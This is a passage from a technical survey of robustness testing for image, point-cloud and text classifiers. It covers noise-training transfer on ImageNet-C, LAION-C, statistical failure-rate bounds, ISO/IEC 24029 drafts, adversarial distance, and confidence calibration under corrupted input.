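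Because Gaussian noise is part of ImageNet-C, Rusak and colleagues also measured accuracy without the three noise corruptions. Accuracy on the other 12 still rose, from 42.3% to 47.1%. They trained another network on speckle noise, which the benchmark's rules allow. The table shows accuracy on some of the corruptions.

| Corruption | Ordinary training | Gaussian noise | Speckle noise |
|---|---|---|---|
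| Gaussian noise | 29% | 58% | 55% |
| Impulse noise | 24% | 57% | 49% |
| Frosted-glass blur | 27% | 38% | 32% |
| Pixelation | 45% | 55% | 49% |
| JPEG compression | 53% | 62% | 58% |
| Snow | 33% | 35% | 34% |
| Contrast | 39% | 39% | 41% |
| Fog | 46% | 44% | 46% |
| All 15 | 39% | 49% | 46% |

The benefit carried over to other corruptions, but unevenly. The three noise corruptions make up a fifth of the benchmark but account for about 60% of the total gain from training with Gaussian noise and three quarters of the gain from training with speckle noise. Most of the rest came from corruptions that destroy fine detail, such as blur and compression. There was almost no gain on fog and contrast, which change the whole picture smoothly.

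Rusak and colleagues found that matching the test more closely made the benefit narrower. Training on the exact five strengths of Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C raised accuracy on that noise from 58% to 67%, but lowered accuracy on the 12 other corruptions from 47.1% to 45.2%.

The results conflict most sharply with those from 2018 on impulse noise, which is close to salt-and-pepper noise. Training on Gaussian noise more than doubled accuracy on impulse noise, whereas Geirhos and colleagues had found no transfer between two equally similar noises. Rusak and colleagues point out that the earlier study used "vastly higher noise severities", and its salt-and-pepper noise did replace up to 95% of the pixels. But severity can explain at most part of the conflict, because at 50% replacement the root-mean-square change to a mid-grey pixel is 0.35, about the same as for Gaussian noise with a standard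 deviation of 0.5 after clipping (0.36).

Geirhos and colleagues turned the pictures grey and cut their contrast to 30% before adding the uniform noise, so the noise was harsher than it sounds. Their training also differed from that of Rusak and colleagues, who kept half the pictures clean and started from a trained network. Rusak and colleagues got worse results when they started from scratch. Because all these things differed at once, we can't tell from the two studies which one mattered.

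### Augmentations that resemble the test

A network can also train on images that resemble the test's corruptions without training on the corruptions themselves. AugMix scored 50.4% on the 12 corruptions other than noise, higher than either kind of noise training. It leaves out the image operations that overlap with ImageNet-C, but Rusak and colleagues noticed that one operation it keeps, posterization, produces images that look like the benchmark's JPEG compression.

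Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, investigated how much it matters whether the changes made to training pictures resemble the test corruptions. They began with motion blur on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. None of their networks had trained on blur, but those trained with geometric changes, such as shifts, did much better on blurred pictures than an ordinary network, while those trained with colour changes did not. The training overlaid several altered copies of each picture, and a stack of slightly shifted copies looks much like motion blur.

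To measure resemblance, Mintun and colleagues used the last hidden layer of an ordinary network, which describes each picture as a list of numbers:

1. Apply an image change $t$ to 100 pictures and average the resulting shifts in these numbers. Call the result $f(t)$.
2. Do this for 100 random draws $c$ of a corruption and average them.
3. Do the same for 100,000 random augmentations $a$ from the training method, without averaging over them.
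4. Take the distance from the average corruption to the nearest augmentation:

$$d=\min_{a}\big\lVert f(a)-\mathbb{E}_{c}[f(c)]\big\rVert$$

They chose the nearest augmentation instead of the average one because of another experiment, in which they trained networks on mixtures of impulse noise and motion blur with less and less impulse noise. Errors on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training pictures contained it. A network apparently needs only a few examples of a corruption to handle it well.

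Mintun and colleagues then trained a network with each of the $2^9=512$ possible combinations of nine simple operations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6, so networks whose training came closer to the corruption usually made fewer mistakes. Brightness was one of the exceptions. Part of this correlation may arise because a combination with more operations has more chances to come close to any corruption. But the distances also depended on how closely particular operations resembled particular corruptions. Adding sideways shifts brought the training much closer to motion blur and hardly closer to impulse noise. Adding solarization, which creates bright pixels, did the opposite.

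If the gains come from training on images that resemble the test corruptions, they should shrink on corruptions that look different. Mintun and colleagues tested this with a second set of corruptions, chosen to be far from the standard ones by the researchers' own measure of similarity. Methods designed for robustness did significantly worse on the new set, though some still beat ordinary training.

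### Both test sets in 2025

*Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (Siedel, Regmi and colleagues, December 2025) reports results on both the standard and the dissimilar corruptions. The table shows accuracy on two sets of small pictures: CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Random erasing blanks out part of a picture, while Mixup and CutMix combine two pictures and their labels. The method in the last row combines computer-generated pictures, textures borrowed from paintings and random simple operations.

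| Training | CIFAR-100, standard | CIFAR-100, dissimilar | TinyImageNet, standard | TinyImageNet, dissimilar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 48.1% | 46.7% | 24.7% | 31.0% |
| Random erasing | 48.8% | 52.3% | 26.4% | 32.1% |
| Random erasing and noise | 62.4% | 55.9% | 27.5% | 33.3% |
| Mixup and CutMix | 53.0% | 58.1% | 30.3% | 38.2% |
| AugMix | 63.0% | 58.3% | 36.1% | 34.0% |
| Generated pictures, painted textures and simple operations | 71.1% | 61.6% | 49.3% | 44.7% |

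On CIFAR-100, adding noise to random erasing raised the score by 13.6 points on the standard corruptions and 3.6 on the dissimilar ones. The comparison is fair because the two sets were about equally hard for the ordinary network. Siedel and colleagues also excluded from training every type of noise that appears in the tests, yet the gain was still mostly limited to the standard corruptions. On TinyImageNet, however, noise added just over one point on both sets.

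The choice of test set can also reverse a ranking. On TinyImageNet, AugMix beat Mixup and CutMix by 5.8 points on the standard corruptions but lost to them by 4.2 on the dissimilar ones. The method in the last row had the highest accuracy in every column, which is good evidence that some of its benefit is general. These results come from the best of three training runs on small pictures, so the gains may differ in size on full-sized photographs.

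### Mixed point clouds

Training on mixed shapes had a similar effect in 3D. Sun and colleagues tried several augmentation methods on the six architectures in their ModelNet40-C study. PointCutMix-R combines random subsets of points from two shapes in one cloud. PointMixup moves the points of one shape partway towards those of another, and RSMix joins a compact piece of one shape to a piece of another without overlap. The table shows average error rates, with the lowest in each column in bold.

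| Training | Density | Noise | Transformation | All 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 33.8% | 26.2% | 18.4% | 26.1% |
| PointCutMix-R | 28.5% | **12.7%** | 14.8% | **18.7%** |
| PointMixup | 30.6% | 18.2% | **14.1%** | 21.0% |
| RSMix | **26.8%** | 17.3% | 17.4% | 20.5% |

Each method did best on the corruptions its output resembles. In a PointCutMix-R cloud, the points of one shape are stray points around the other, and the method halved the error on noise. PointMixup produces smoothly deformed shapes, and RSMix leaves separate clusters with gaps between them. Sun and colleagues proposed resemblance as the explanation after seeing the results and did not measure it. PointCutMix-R also reduced errors by 16% on density corruptions and 20% on transformations.

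ModelNet40-C lets developers train on corruptions similar to those in the test if they disclose it. Such training can complicate the use of scores to explain why a network is robust. Tian, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Desensitizing for Improving Corruption Robustness in Point Cloud Classification through Adversarial Training* that ordinary networks depend heavily on a few key points, while more robust ones rely on the points more evenly. But in one of their comparisons, the more robust network had trained on corruptions similar to those in the test, so its robustness may have come from that training as well as from its use of more points.

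### LAION-C

Developers who train on web images usually can't list the corruptions in their data. Li and colleagues searched LAION, a huge public collection of captioned web images, for the names of ImageNet-C corruptions and related terms. They easily found similar images in all four groups (noise, blur, weather and digital damage). If a few examples are enough, as in the experiment with impulse noise, ImageNet-C may no longer test how models trained on web images handle new corruptions.

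The LAION-C benchmark applies six artificial distortions at five strengths to 4,368 ImageNet photographs in 16 broad categories. The researchers tested 58 image classifiers and the chatbots GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both from 2024. For comparison, 19 people each classified 600 distorted pictures in a darkened room. They saw each picture for 2.5 seconds, then had 2 seconds to choose a category. The table shows the highest published accuracy for a model and for a person on each distortion, averaged over the five strengths.

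| Distortion | What it does | Best model | Best person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | replaces each tile with a small picture of similar colour | 53.6% | 58.0% |
| Glitch | moves blocks sideways and separates the colours | 78.2% | 78.7% |
| Vertical lines | redraws the picture in short, bent strokes | 58.2% | 55.3% |
| Luminance checkerboard | changes the brightness of squares in a checkerboard pattern | 98.6% | 63.4% |
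| Geometric shapes | covers the picture with overlapping shapes | 81.0% | 40.4% |
| Stickers | covers the picture with patches from other photographs | 53.4% | 35.7% |

The best single model, a large classifier called EVA-G, averaged 67.5% over the six distortions. The best human scores averaged 55.2% and the typical human scores 47.0%. GPT-4o reached 54.1% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 50.2%. In 2018, people were far ahead of networks on most unfamiliar distortions. Li and colleagues conclude that the best models have become better at handling unexpected pictures, not just familiar damage.

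Some of the models had practised something similar in training, which weakens this as evidence of generalization. EVA and BEiT v2 learned partly by filling in hidden square patches of pictures. Li and colleagues suggest that such training may help with covered objects, and their sticker results fit this well. The four EVA and BEiT v2 models in the published table scored between 34.6% and 53.4% on stickers, which are also square patches, while no other classifier exceeded 24.6%. On geometric shapes, however, the two BEiT v2 models scored below 12%, lower than all the others, so their advantage on stickers did not extend to every kind of covering.

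The models' lead over people also comes mainly from the checkerboard and the two distortions that cover the object. At the highest strength, shapes or stickers hide more than 90% of the object. Li and colleagues suspect that models then guess from the remaining background, which can give a correct answer without the model recognising the partly hidden object.

### How new are the distortions?

Li and colleagues give two measurements as evidence that LAION-C is less familiar to web-trained models than ImageNet-C. Models score lower on LAION-C, and its images differ more from those in LAION. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) from LAION, which compares the average and spread of image features computed by a neural network, was about 70 for LAION-C and 40 for ImageNet-C.

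The difficulty of a distorted picture is weak evidence that it is new to a model, because a picture can also be hard when most of the object is missing. Li and colleagues also set the distortion strengths so that either people or a typical model would be guessing at the highest level, so low scores were partly a result of the design. The distorted pictures still contain a good deal that a model can learn from. When the researchers trained one large model on more than 336,000 pictures with the same distortions, its average score rose from about 57% to 88%. This shows that exposure can raise a score substantially, but it doesn't show that the model had no exposure before this training.

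FID has a different weakness, which is that it compares whole collections. Mintun and colleagues found that average distance predicted errors poorly and that the nearest training examples mattered more. A web collection could be far from LAION-C on average and still contain thousands of photo mosaics. FID also doesn't reliably show what a network can learn from a set of pictures. Siedel and colleagues trained networks entirely on computer-generated pictures and got the best robustness when they gave all the pictures painted textures, which more than doubled the distance from real photographs.

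Models also rank similarly on the two benchmarks. Among 40 models that scored at least 60% on ImageNet-C, the rank correlation with LAION-C (Kendall's tau) was 0.66. If there are no ties, about 83% of model pairs are in the same order on both. Earlier exposure may have inflated the ImageNet-C scores of web-trained models without changing most comparisons between them. The rankings could also agree because models that are better overall do better on both benchmarks.

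### Filtering the training data

A more direct test would remove the suspected exposure and train the model again:

1. Search the training collection for pictures that resemble a test corruption, and remove them.
2. Remove the same number of pictures at random from another copy of the collection, matching their subjects as closely as possible.
3. Train the same design from scratch on each copy, several times with different random seeds.
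4. Compare the models' clean accuracy and their accuracy under the corruption.

The effect of exposure is then

$$\text{exposure effect}=A_{\text{corr}}(\text{random removal})-A_{\text{corr}}(\text{targeted removal})$$

Suppose one model is trained after removing random pictures from the training set, and another after removing the noisy pictures found by a search. The two are equally accurate on clean pictures, but the first gets 70% of noisy test pictures right and the second gets 55%. The noisy training pictures would then account for 15 points of the first model's score. If both models got 70%, the noisy training pictures could not explain the good score, provided the search had found nearly all of them.

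That condition is hard to meet, because a few missed examples may be enough to teach the model the corruption. Researchers could check the filter by adding a known number of noisy pictures back to the collection and measuring how quickly accuracy rises. If it jumps after only a few are added, the filtered collection probably contained very few noisy pictures. They should also test corruptions that the filter did not target, since removing noisy pictures might weaken the model against blur as well. Training a large model several times takes a lot of computation, but smaller models would at least show how strong the effect can be.

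### Adapting a model during the test

Some methods expose a model to the corruption during the test. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (Maharana, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) describes test-time adaptation, in which a model updates itself on the incoming test data without seeing the correct answers. The fixed model $f$ becomes $f_B$, which depends on the batch $B$ of test inputs it has just received. The score may then change with the batch size, the order of the inputs and whether they all have the same corruption.

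Sun and colleagues tried two such methods on ModelNet40-C. The first recalculates the averages and spreads that the network uses to rescale its internal values, and it lowered the average error from 26.1% to 20.5%. The second, TENT, also adjusts some of the network's weights to make its predictions more confident, and it lowered the average error to 19.9%. TENT helped even with simulated LiDAR scans, where the error fell from 71.6% to 54.1%. Combining TENT with PointCutMix-R training lowered the overall average error to 15.4%.

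A gain from adaptation is useful for a car that drives through fog for an hour, but it does not show how the car would handle the first foggy picture. A fair comparison therefore reports results for the same model with and without adaptation. According to Maharana and colleagues, a model that adapts over longer periods may forget what it originally learned, and its mistakes can build up because it learns from its own uncertain answers.

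Adaptation can also make a model overconfident. In *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation*, Nam, Kim and colleagues (2025) ran TENT on CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise and found that the gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy tripled over the run.

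## What an average leaves out: rare failures, worst cases and confidence

A network that generalizes well can still fail on the same few inputs every time. A change far smaller than the noise in the test may also make it fail, or its confidence may stay high as its errors increase. Its average accuracy under corruption doesn't show any of these faults.

### How many draws a claim needs

Suppose a tester draws random noise $n$ times, independently, and the network never fails. If its true failure rate were $p$, the chance of this clean record would be $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

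$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

With no failures in 3,000 draws, the bound is about 0.1%. A single failure raises the number of draws needed by more than half.

| Claim: failure rate below | Draws needed with no failures | Draws needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 470 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 47,000 |
| One in a million | 3 million | 4.7 million |
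| One in a billion | 3 billion | 4.7 billion |

A perfect test record is therefore weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. Brom (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, tested Laya, an open model that chooses between listed options and gives each a probability. A fine-tuned version made no errors on the 650 requests it was most confident about, but the lower bound on its accuracy was only 99.5%.

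Testing many settings weakens the bounds further. ImageNet-C has 75 combinations of corruption and severity, and each 95% bound has up to a 5% chance of being too low. To keep the chance that any of them is too low to at most 5%, the tester can divide the 5% by 75. With no failures in $n$ draws, the bound for each setting is then about $7.3/n$, or 0.24% for 3,000 draws.

Every such bound applies only to the noise distribution that the tester sampled. A network that never failed in tests with Gaussian noise at $\sigma=0.1$ may fail more often than the bound allows at $\sigma=0.2$ or under blur.

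### Many draws on one input

The draws must also cover many inputs. In the invented example from the discussion of rare and worst cases, network A fails on 1% of the corrupted copies of every photograph, while network B fails on every corrupted copy of one photograph in a hundred and on none of the copies of the other photographs. The table shows how easily a tester could miss B's fault with 3,000 draws.

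| Photographs | Draws per photograph | Chance of seeing no failure by network B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 99% |
| 30 | 100 | 74% |
| 300 | 10 | 5% |
| 3,000 | 1 | less than one in a trillion |

In the first row, the bound of 0.1% is valid for that one photograph but not for any other. In general, with $N$ inputs, $C$ draws for each and $p(x)$ again the chance of failure on input $x$, the variance of the measured failure rate is

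$$\text{Var}(\hat p)=\frac{\text{Var}[p(x)]}{N}+\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[p(x)(1-p(x))\big]}{NC}$$

More draws per input shrink only the second term. For network B that term is already zero, so only more photographs can help.

Wang and colleagues measure statistical robustness as the average of $p(x)$ over all inputs. They note that a small group of weak inputs usually accounts for most of this average. A tester can therefore measure the sturdy inputs very imprecisely without changing the average much, which is another reason one draw per input is often enough.

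However, one noise draw per input does not distinguish network A from network B, because both fail about 1% of the time. Drawing fresh noise for only the inputs that failed does distinguish them, and it takes little extra compute. Network B will fail on those inputs again every time, while network A will fail again only about once in a hundred.

Plain sampling takes too long for an input with a very small $p(x)$. A 2018 method by Webb and colleagues splits the rare failure into a chain of more common events, each bringing the network closer to a wrong answer. If there are six events and each has a 10% chance once the previous one has happened, the failure has a chance of $0.1^6$, or one in a million. The tester can estimate the chance of each event from far fewer samples, but needs the network's scores for each class, not just its final answers.

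### A bound on the average error

Levene and Harris bound a different quantity, the average error over a whole dataset. For noise of strength $\sigma$, their measure is the smallest $\theta$ that the mean squared error stays below with 95% probability:

$$\rho(\sigma)=\min\big\{\theta:\ \mathbb{P}(\text{MSE}_\sigma\le\theta)\ge 0.95\big\}$$

For classifiers, they replace the mean squared error with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the network's probabilities and the correct answer. They divide $\rho(\sigma)$ by the error on undamaged data and plot the result, which they call a robustness curve, against $\sigma$, measured in units of each variable's natural spread. The table shows two results for five small networks, with noise added to all numerical entries.

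| Data | Noise at which the bound reaches twice the clean error | Robustness index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer deaths by year | 0.05 | 0.99 |
| Flu vaccination rates | 0.07 | 0.66 |
| Breast cancer | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Heart disease | not reached at 1.0 | 0.28 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.15 | 0.17 |

The two columns contradict each other: the network for cancer deaths has the best index, but its error doubles under less noise than any other network's. The index rescales each curve to run from 0 to 1, so it compares only their shapes and ignores their height. The fitted curve for cancer deaths levels off at about 240 times the clean error, and the one for heart disease at about twice the clean error. The first column is more useful for judging how much noise a network tolerates.

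On a large dataset, the average error barely varies between repetitions of the test, so the bound ends up close to the average itself.

### Statistical tests in ISO/IEC 24029

ISO (2021) lists four requirements for a statistical assessment in the first part of ISO/IEC 24029, its series on the robustness of neural networks: appropriate data, a chosen model setting (such as numerical precision), appropriate metrics and a statistical test to decide whether the model is robust enough. It warns that test inputs are unlikely to vary enough to guarantee anything about performance. In the second part, ISO (2023) says that statistics can demonstrate robustness but that proving it requires formal mathematical analysis.

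The draft third part of ISO's standard (ISO, 2025) is about statistical methods. It requires developers to describe the intended conditions of use, and to set a threshold before the test and justify it. They must test each kind of damage separately where possible, and also in meaningful combinations. The draft describes estimates of failure probability as "not sound", meaning they can find failures but cannot guarantee that none remain. ISO closed voting on the draft in April 2026, and the final standard may differ.

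Under the draft's rule for tests of a specific kind of damage, a system passes if its measured failure rate is below the threshold. A system with no failures in 100 draws would therefore pass a threshold of 0.1%, although those draws rule out only failure rates above about 3%. Requiring the upper bound on the failure rate to be below the threshold would fix this, and would also be consistent with the first part, which calls for a statistical test.

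Brom's experiments show how much this matters in a related task. Software can act on a model's answer when its confidence exceeds a threshold and send the other cases to a person. Brom chose thresholds so that a target share of the automatic decisions, such as 95% or 99%, would be correct, and repeated this with many random samples of calibration data. In 147 of 190 evaluations, thresholds based on measured accuracy alone missed the target in more than 5% of the samples. A method called Learn then Test, which applies a statistical test to each candidate threshold, missed it in no more than 5% of the samples in all 190 evaluations, but it allowed fewer automatic decisions. For Jev, a commercial model of the same type as Laya, they fell from 659 to 478 per 1,000.

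Even this safeguard failed when the data changed slightly. Brom used about 3,000 new Portuguese requests from the same collection, on which the fine-tuned Laya's accuracy dropped from 97.5% to 96.5%. The thresholds from Learn then Test missed a 99% target in 30% of the samples.

### The distance to the nearest error

Random draws are also a poor way to find the most harmful change to an input. Ford and colleagues explain why with a linear classifier, which adds up weighted pixel values and compares the total with a threshold. Its boundary between right and wrong answers is flat, so all the errors lie on one side of it, in what mathematicians call a half-space. Take a photograph that the classifier gets right:

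1. Let $d$ be the distance from the photograph to the boundary, and $w$ the direction of the shortest path there, written as a list of numbers whose squares add up to 1.
2. Add Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value. The classifier fails if the noise pushes the photograph further than $d$ in the direction $w$, that is, if $w\cdot\varepsilon>d$.
3. The push $w\cdot\varepsilon=\sum_i w_i\varepsilon_i$ is a weighted sum of independent Gaussian numbers. It is therefore Gaussian too, with variance $\sigma^2\sum_i w_i^2=\sigma^2$.
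4. The failure rate is $p=\mathbb{P}(w\cdot\varepsilon>d)=\Phi(-d/\sigma)$, where $\Phi(t)$ is the chance that a standard Gaussian number is below $t$.
5. Solving for the distance gives

$$d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

For $p=1\%$ and $\sigma=0.1$, the nearest error is about 0.23 away. The noise has a typical length of $\sigma\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of pixel values. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the noise has a length of about 39. The classifier errs on only 1% of such noise, but a chosen change less than a hundredth as long can fool it. Spread evenly over the photograph, that change would alter each value by 0.0006, about a seventh of one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

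The difference arises because noise spreads its length over 150,528 independent directions, and only one of them leads straight to the boundary. Reducing the failure rate only slightly changes the difference, as the next table shows for $\sigma=0.1$.

| Failure rate under noise | Distance to the nearest error | Typical length of the noise |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 | 39 |
| 1% | 0.23 | 39 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 | 39 |
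| One in a million | 0.48 | 39 |
| One in a billion | 0.60 | 39 |

A tester who sees no failures in 3,000 random draws can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%. For a linear classifier tested with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1 per pixel, that bound means there are no errors within a distance of 0.31 of the original input. Three billion draws without a failure would less than double this distance.

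### How well real networks fit

The boundary of a neural network is curved, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on several image classifiers. For each test picture, they found the noise level at which the network failed 1% of the time. They also searched for the nearest error with an attack that repeatedly adjusts the picture in the direction that most increases the network's error. Most pictures lay close to the formula's predicted line. The largest deviation came from a network trained on the most harmful changes that a search can find, a method called adversarial training. Its nearest known errors were further away than predicted.

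For an individual picture, the formula gives only a rough scale. Ford and colleagues added noise with $\sigma=0.08$ to a photograph of a panda, and 0.1% of the noisy copies were classified as "miniature poodle". From that rate, the formula gives a distance of 0.246 to the nearest poodle error. Using the attack, they found one at 0.189. When they allowed any wrong class, they found an error at only 0.024, which the formula's estimate did not cover because it was based only on poodle errors.

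The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality extends part of the argument to every classifier. If noise causes errors at a rate $p$ below one half, at least half of the noisy pictures lie within $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ of an error, whatever the shape of the boundary. A flat boundary is the best case. These distances are measured from the noisy pictures, not from the clean one.

A high failure rate under random noise implies that errors are nearby, but a low rate does not imply that they are far away. The errors might occupy a thin region close to the clean photograph, which random noise would almost never hit but an attacker could find at once. Testing more types of random corruption does not solve this problem, and neither does reporting the worst setting on a fixed list, as VLM-RobustBench does.

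### Do the two kinds of robustness improve together?

If noise errors and nearby errors have the same source, training against one should help with the other. Wang and colleagues compared four ways of training a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The table shows test accuracy. They measured the noise on rescaled inputs, where 0.157 is about 8 steps out of 255 per pixel value.

| Training | Clean | Random noise up to 0.157 | Random noise up to 0.5 | Worst change up to 0.157 |
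|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.9% | 89.4% | 57.6% | 0.0% |
| Noise up to 0.157 | 92.2% | 92.4% | 76.0% | 0.2% |
| Noise up to 0.5 | 87.9% | 88.1% | 89.9% | 3.0% |
| Adversarial, up to 0.157 | 88.1% | 88.1% | 86.1% | 40.1% |

The second network was right 92.4% of the time under random noise, but only 0.2% of the time when an attacker chose changes of the same size per pixel. Noise training may well have moved the errors further from the original pictures, but an attacker allowed changes this large could still find them almost every time. Adversarial training improved accuracy under chosen changes and strong noise, but lowered it by almost five percentage points on clean pictures.

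Wang and colleagues recommend noise training for random damage. It beat adversarial training by about four points when the test noise matched the training noise, and adversarial training took about six times as long. However, *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of training methods, found that in most cases adversarial training improved both kinds of robustness more than methods aimed at random noise did, with little or no overhead. The results may differ because the advantage of noise training depends on knowing the test noise in advance. In the table above, the network trained only on mild noise scored ten points less than the adversarially trained one under noise up to 0.5.

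Neither adversarial training nor noise training helps with all corruptions. Ford and colleagues found that both raised average accuracy by similar amounts on the CIFAR-10 version of the ImageNet-C corruptions. Adversarial training helped more with blur, and noise training helped more with noise. Both made the networks much worse under severe fog and loss of contrast. At the highest severity of contrast loss, the adversarially trained network classified 55.3% of images correctly, compared with 85.7% for the ordinary network.

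Because accuracy under noise is linked to resistance to attacks, testing with noise is an easy check on claims about security. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences that had seemed to stop attacks but had only made errors harder for the search to find. None improved accuracy under Gaussian noise, so a noise test would have raised doubts about them. The check can mislead, though, since one network for handwritten digits became more resistant to small, deliberately chosen changes without becoming more accurate under noise.

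### Calibration and how to measure it

Many systems use a model's confidence to decide when to ask a person for help, so it matters whether confidence falls when corrupted input makes the model less accurate. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be correct.

The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups answers by confidence and averages the gaps. In this invented example, a classifier labels 100 noisy photographs:

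| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 45 | 75% | 15 points |
| 60% | 40 | 22 | 55% | 5 points |

The calibration error is $0.6\times15+0.4\times5=11$ points. As a formula, with $n_b$ of the $n$ answers in group $b$,

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b-\text{confidence}_b\big|$$

The classifier got 67 of the 100 photographs right. If it had reported 67% confidence for every one, its calibration error would have been zero, but nobody could have used its confidence to find the mistakes. Researchers therefore also report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

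Developers often correct a model's calibration with temperature scaling, which divides all of the model's internal scores by one constant before turning them into probabilities. They choose the constant using undamaged data. Brom cites a 2019 study by Ovadia and colleagues as part of the evidence that this correction can fail when the data change.

### Confident errors on noisy 3D scans

Alonso, Li and Li (*ModelNet40-E*, 2025) trained seven networks on clean shapes only, then measured their calibration on ModelNet40 shapes with noise modelled on a laser scanner. The noise grows with distance to the scanner and the slant of the surface. It also includes a systematic shift and stray points, which make up 4% to 8% of the cloud at the heaviest level. The last column of the table is the sum of accuracy and calibration error, which equals the average confidence if a network was overconfident in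 every group.

| Network | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, heavy noise | Calibration error, clean | Calibration error, heavy noise | Implied confidence, heavy noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet++ | 91.6% | 16.2% | 5.6 | 64.2 | 80% |
| PointMLP | 90.0% | 25.3% | 6.3 | 58.4 | 84% |
| PTv3 | 89.5% | 43.8% | 4.4 | 34.9 | 79% |
| CurveNet | 89.1% | 38.1% | 6.4 | 44.0 | 82% |
| PointNet | 88.9% | 33.8% | 6.3 | 42.7 | 76% |
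| DGCNN | 88.8% | 37.0% | 7.1 | 45.5 | 82% |
| SimpleView | 85.6% | 63.0% | 8.0 | 23.9 | 87% |

Under heavy noise, the networks' accuracy ranged from 16% to 63%, but their implied confidence stayed between 76% and 87%. PointNet++ was wrong five times out of six and still about 80% confident. None of the networks lowered its confidence nearly enough, so the differences in calibration error come mostly from accuracy. Alonso and colleagues also found that confidence became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones as the noise increased.

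Calibration on clean shapes did not predict calibration under noise. SimpleView had the highest calibration error on clean shapes and the lowest under heavy noise. In tests by Ren and colleagues, it had the lowest accuracy under random point dropout, so its success under noise is specific to that kind of corruption.

In ModelNet40-E, high confidence accompanied very low accuracy. This conflicts with the draft ISO standard's suggestion that consistently low entropy, which means high confidence, points to greater robustness. Confidence is evidence of robustness only if the tester also checks it against correct answers under the same corruption.

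### Confidence in misspelled text

Typos have a less clear effect on calibration. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) tested five open decision models with 0.8 to 27 billion weights, which choose from a list of options as Laya does. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, typos at a 20% character rate changed 17% of the answers from the smallest model, Tev1-0.8B, and lowered its accuracy by 10 points. Its calibration error rose by 3 points, but the 95% interval runs from −2 to 9, so the rise could be due to chance. Two larger models each changed 8.3% of their answers, and a third changed 5.0%.

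Tev1-0.8B had a much bigger problem with correctly spelled sentence pairs designed to mislead it. In these pairs, the second sentence reuses words from the first but follows from it only half the time. The model's calibration error on this set was 21 points before any typos were added, compared with 4 points on the ordinary set.

Confidence can also become worse at singling out mistakes. *Unsure but Certain* (2026) describes a test of LLaDA, a diffusion language model, on 400 school maths problems. The AUROC, which here measures how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, was 0.666 on clean text, 0.633 with real misspellings from Wikipedia and 0.575 with randomly swapped characters. Only the random swaps changed numbers in the problems, so this is not a fair comparison of real and artificial typos. A separate confidence estimate proposed in the paper did better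 on the real misspellings, reaching 0.781.

Small changes in accuracy can matter a lot when software acts on a fixed confidence threshold. Brom chose thresholds on clean requests so that at least 95% of the automatic decisions would be correct. Brom then applied the same thresholds to requests with typos in 10% of the words, some swapped words, and missing capitals, punctuation and accents.

| Model and language | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, noisy | Thresholds that missed the target, clean | Thresholds that missed the target, noisy |
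|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13, English | 96.1% | 94.8% | 0% | 75% |
| Jev 1.13, Portuguese | 95.0% | 93.9% | 0% | 15% |
| Fine-tuned Laya, English | 97.3% | 93.9% | 0% | 97% |
| Fine-tuned Laya, Portuguese | 97.3% | 93.9% | 0% | 100% |

Jev lost only 1.3 points in English, but three quarters of the thresholds no longer met the target. It had been accepting nearly every request at an accuracy just above 95%, so a small loss was enough to miss the target. Choosing the thresholds on text with realistic typos would be a simple precaution.

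High confidence did not protect decisions from deliberately chosen typos either. Random typos in 10% of the words lowered the fine-tuned Laya's accuracy in Portuguese by 2.9 points. When Brom searched for the most harmful single typo in each of 200 requests, the typo changed the decision in 27.5% of cases. The model's median confidence in those decisions was 99.99% before the typo was added.

These tests cover small open models and one commercial decision model, so they are a weak guide to the largest chatbots. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that commercial language models are overconfident on average, and more so on hard tasks. Typos make a task harder, so they might increase overconfidence, but that study did not test damaged text.

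### What a test report should state

Readers can judge these gaps only if the report includes information beyond the average accuracy. The next table gives invented entries for a network that recognises traffic signs.

| Item | Example entry | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, $\sigma=0.1$ on the 0-to-1 scale, added in memory and clipped | Which conditions the result covers |
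| Sample | 10,000 different photographs, one draw each | Whether many draws conceal a small number of inputs |
| Average | 97.0% correct, 95% interval 96.7% to 97.3% | Whether a difference between two networks could be chance |
| Repeated failures | 2% of photographs wrong in more than half of 100 further draws | Whether the errors fall on the same inputs |
| Critical cases | No missed stop signs in 3,000 different photographs, upper bound 0.1%, limit of 0.2% set before the test | Whether the sample is large enough for the claim |
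| Chosen changes | 41% correct under the strongest attack tried, with changes up to a length of 0.5 | How far the random result is from the worst case |
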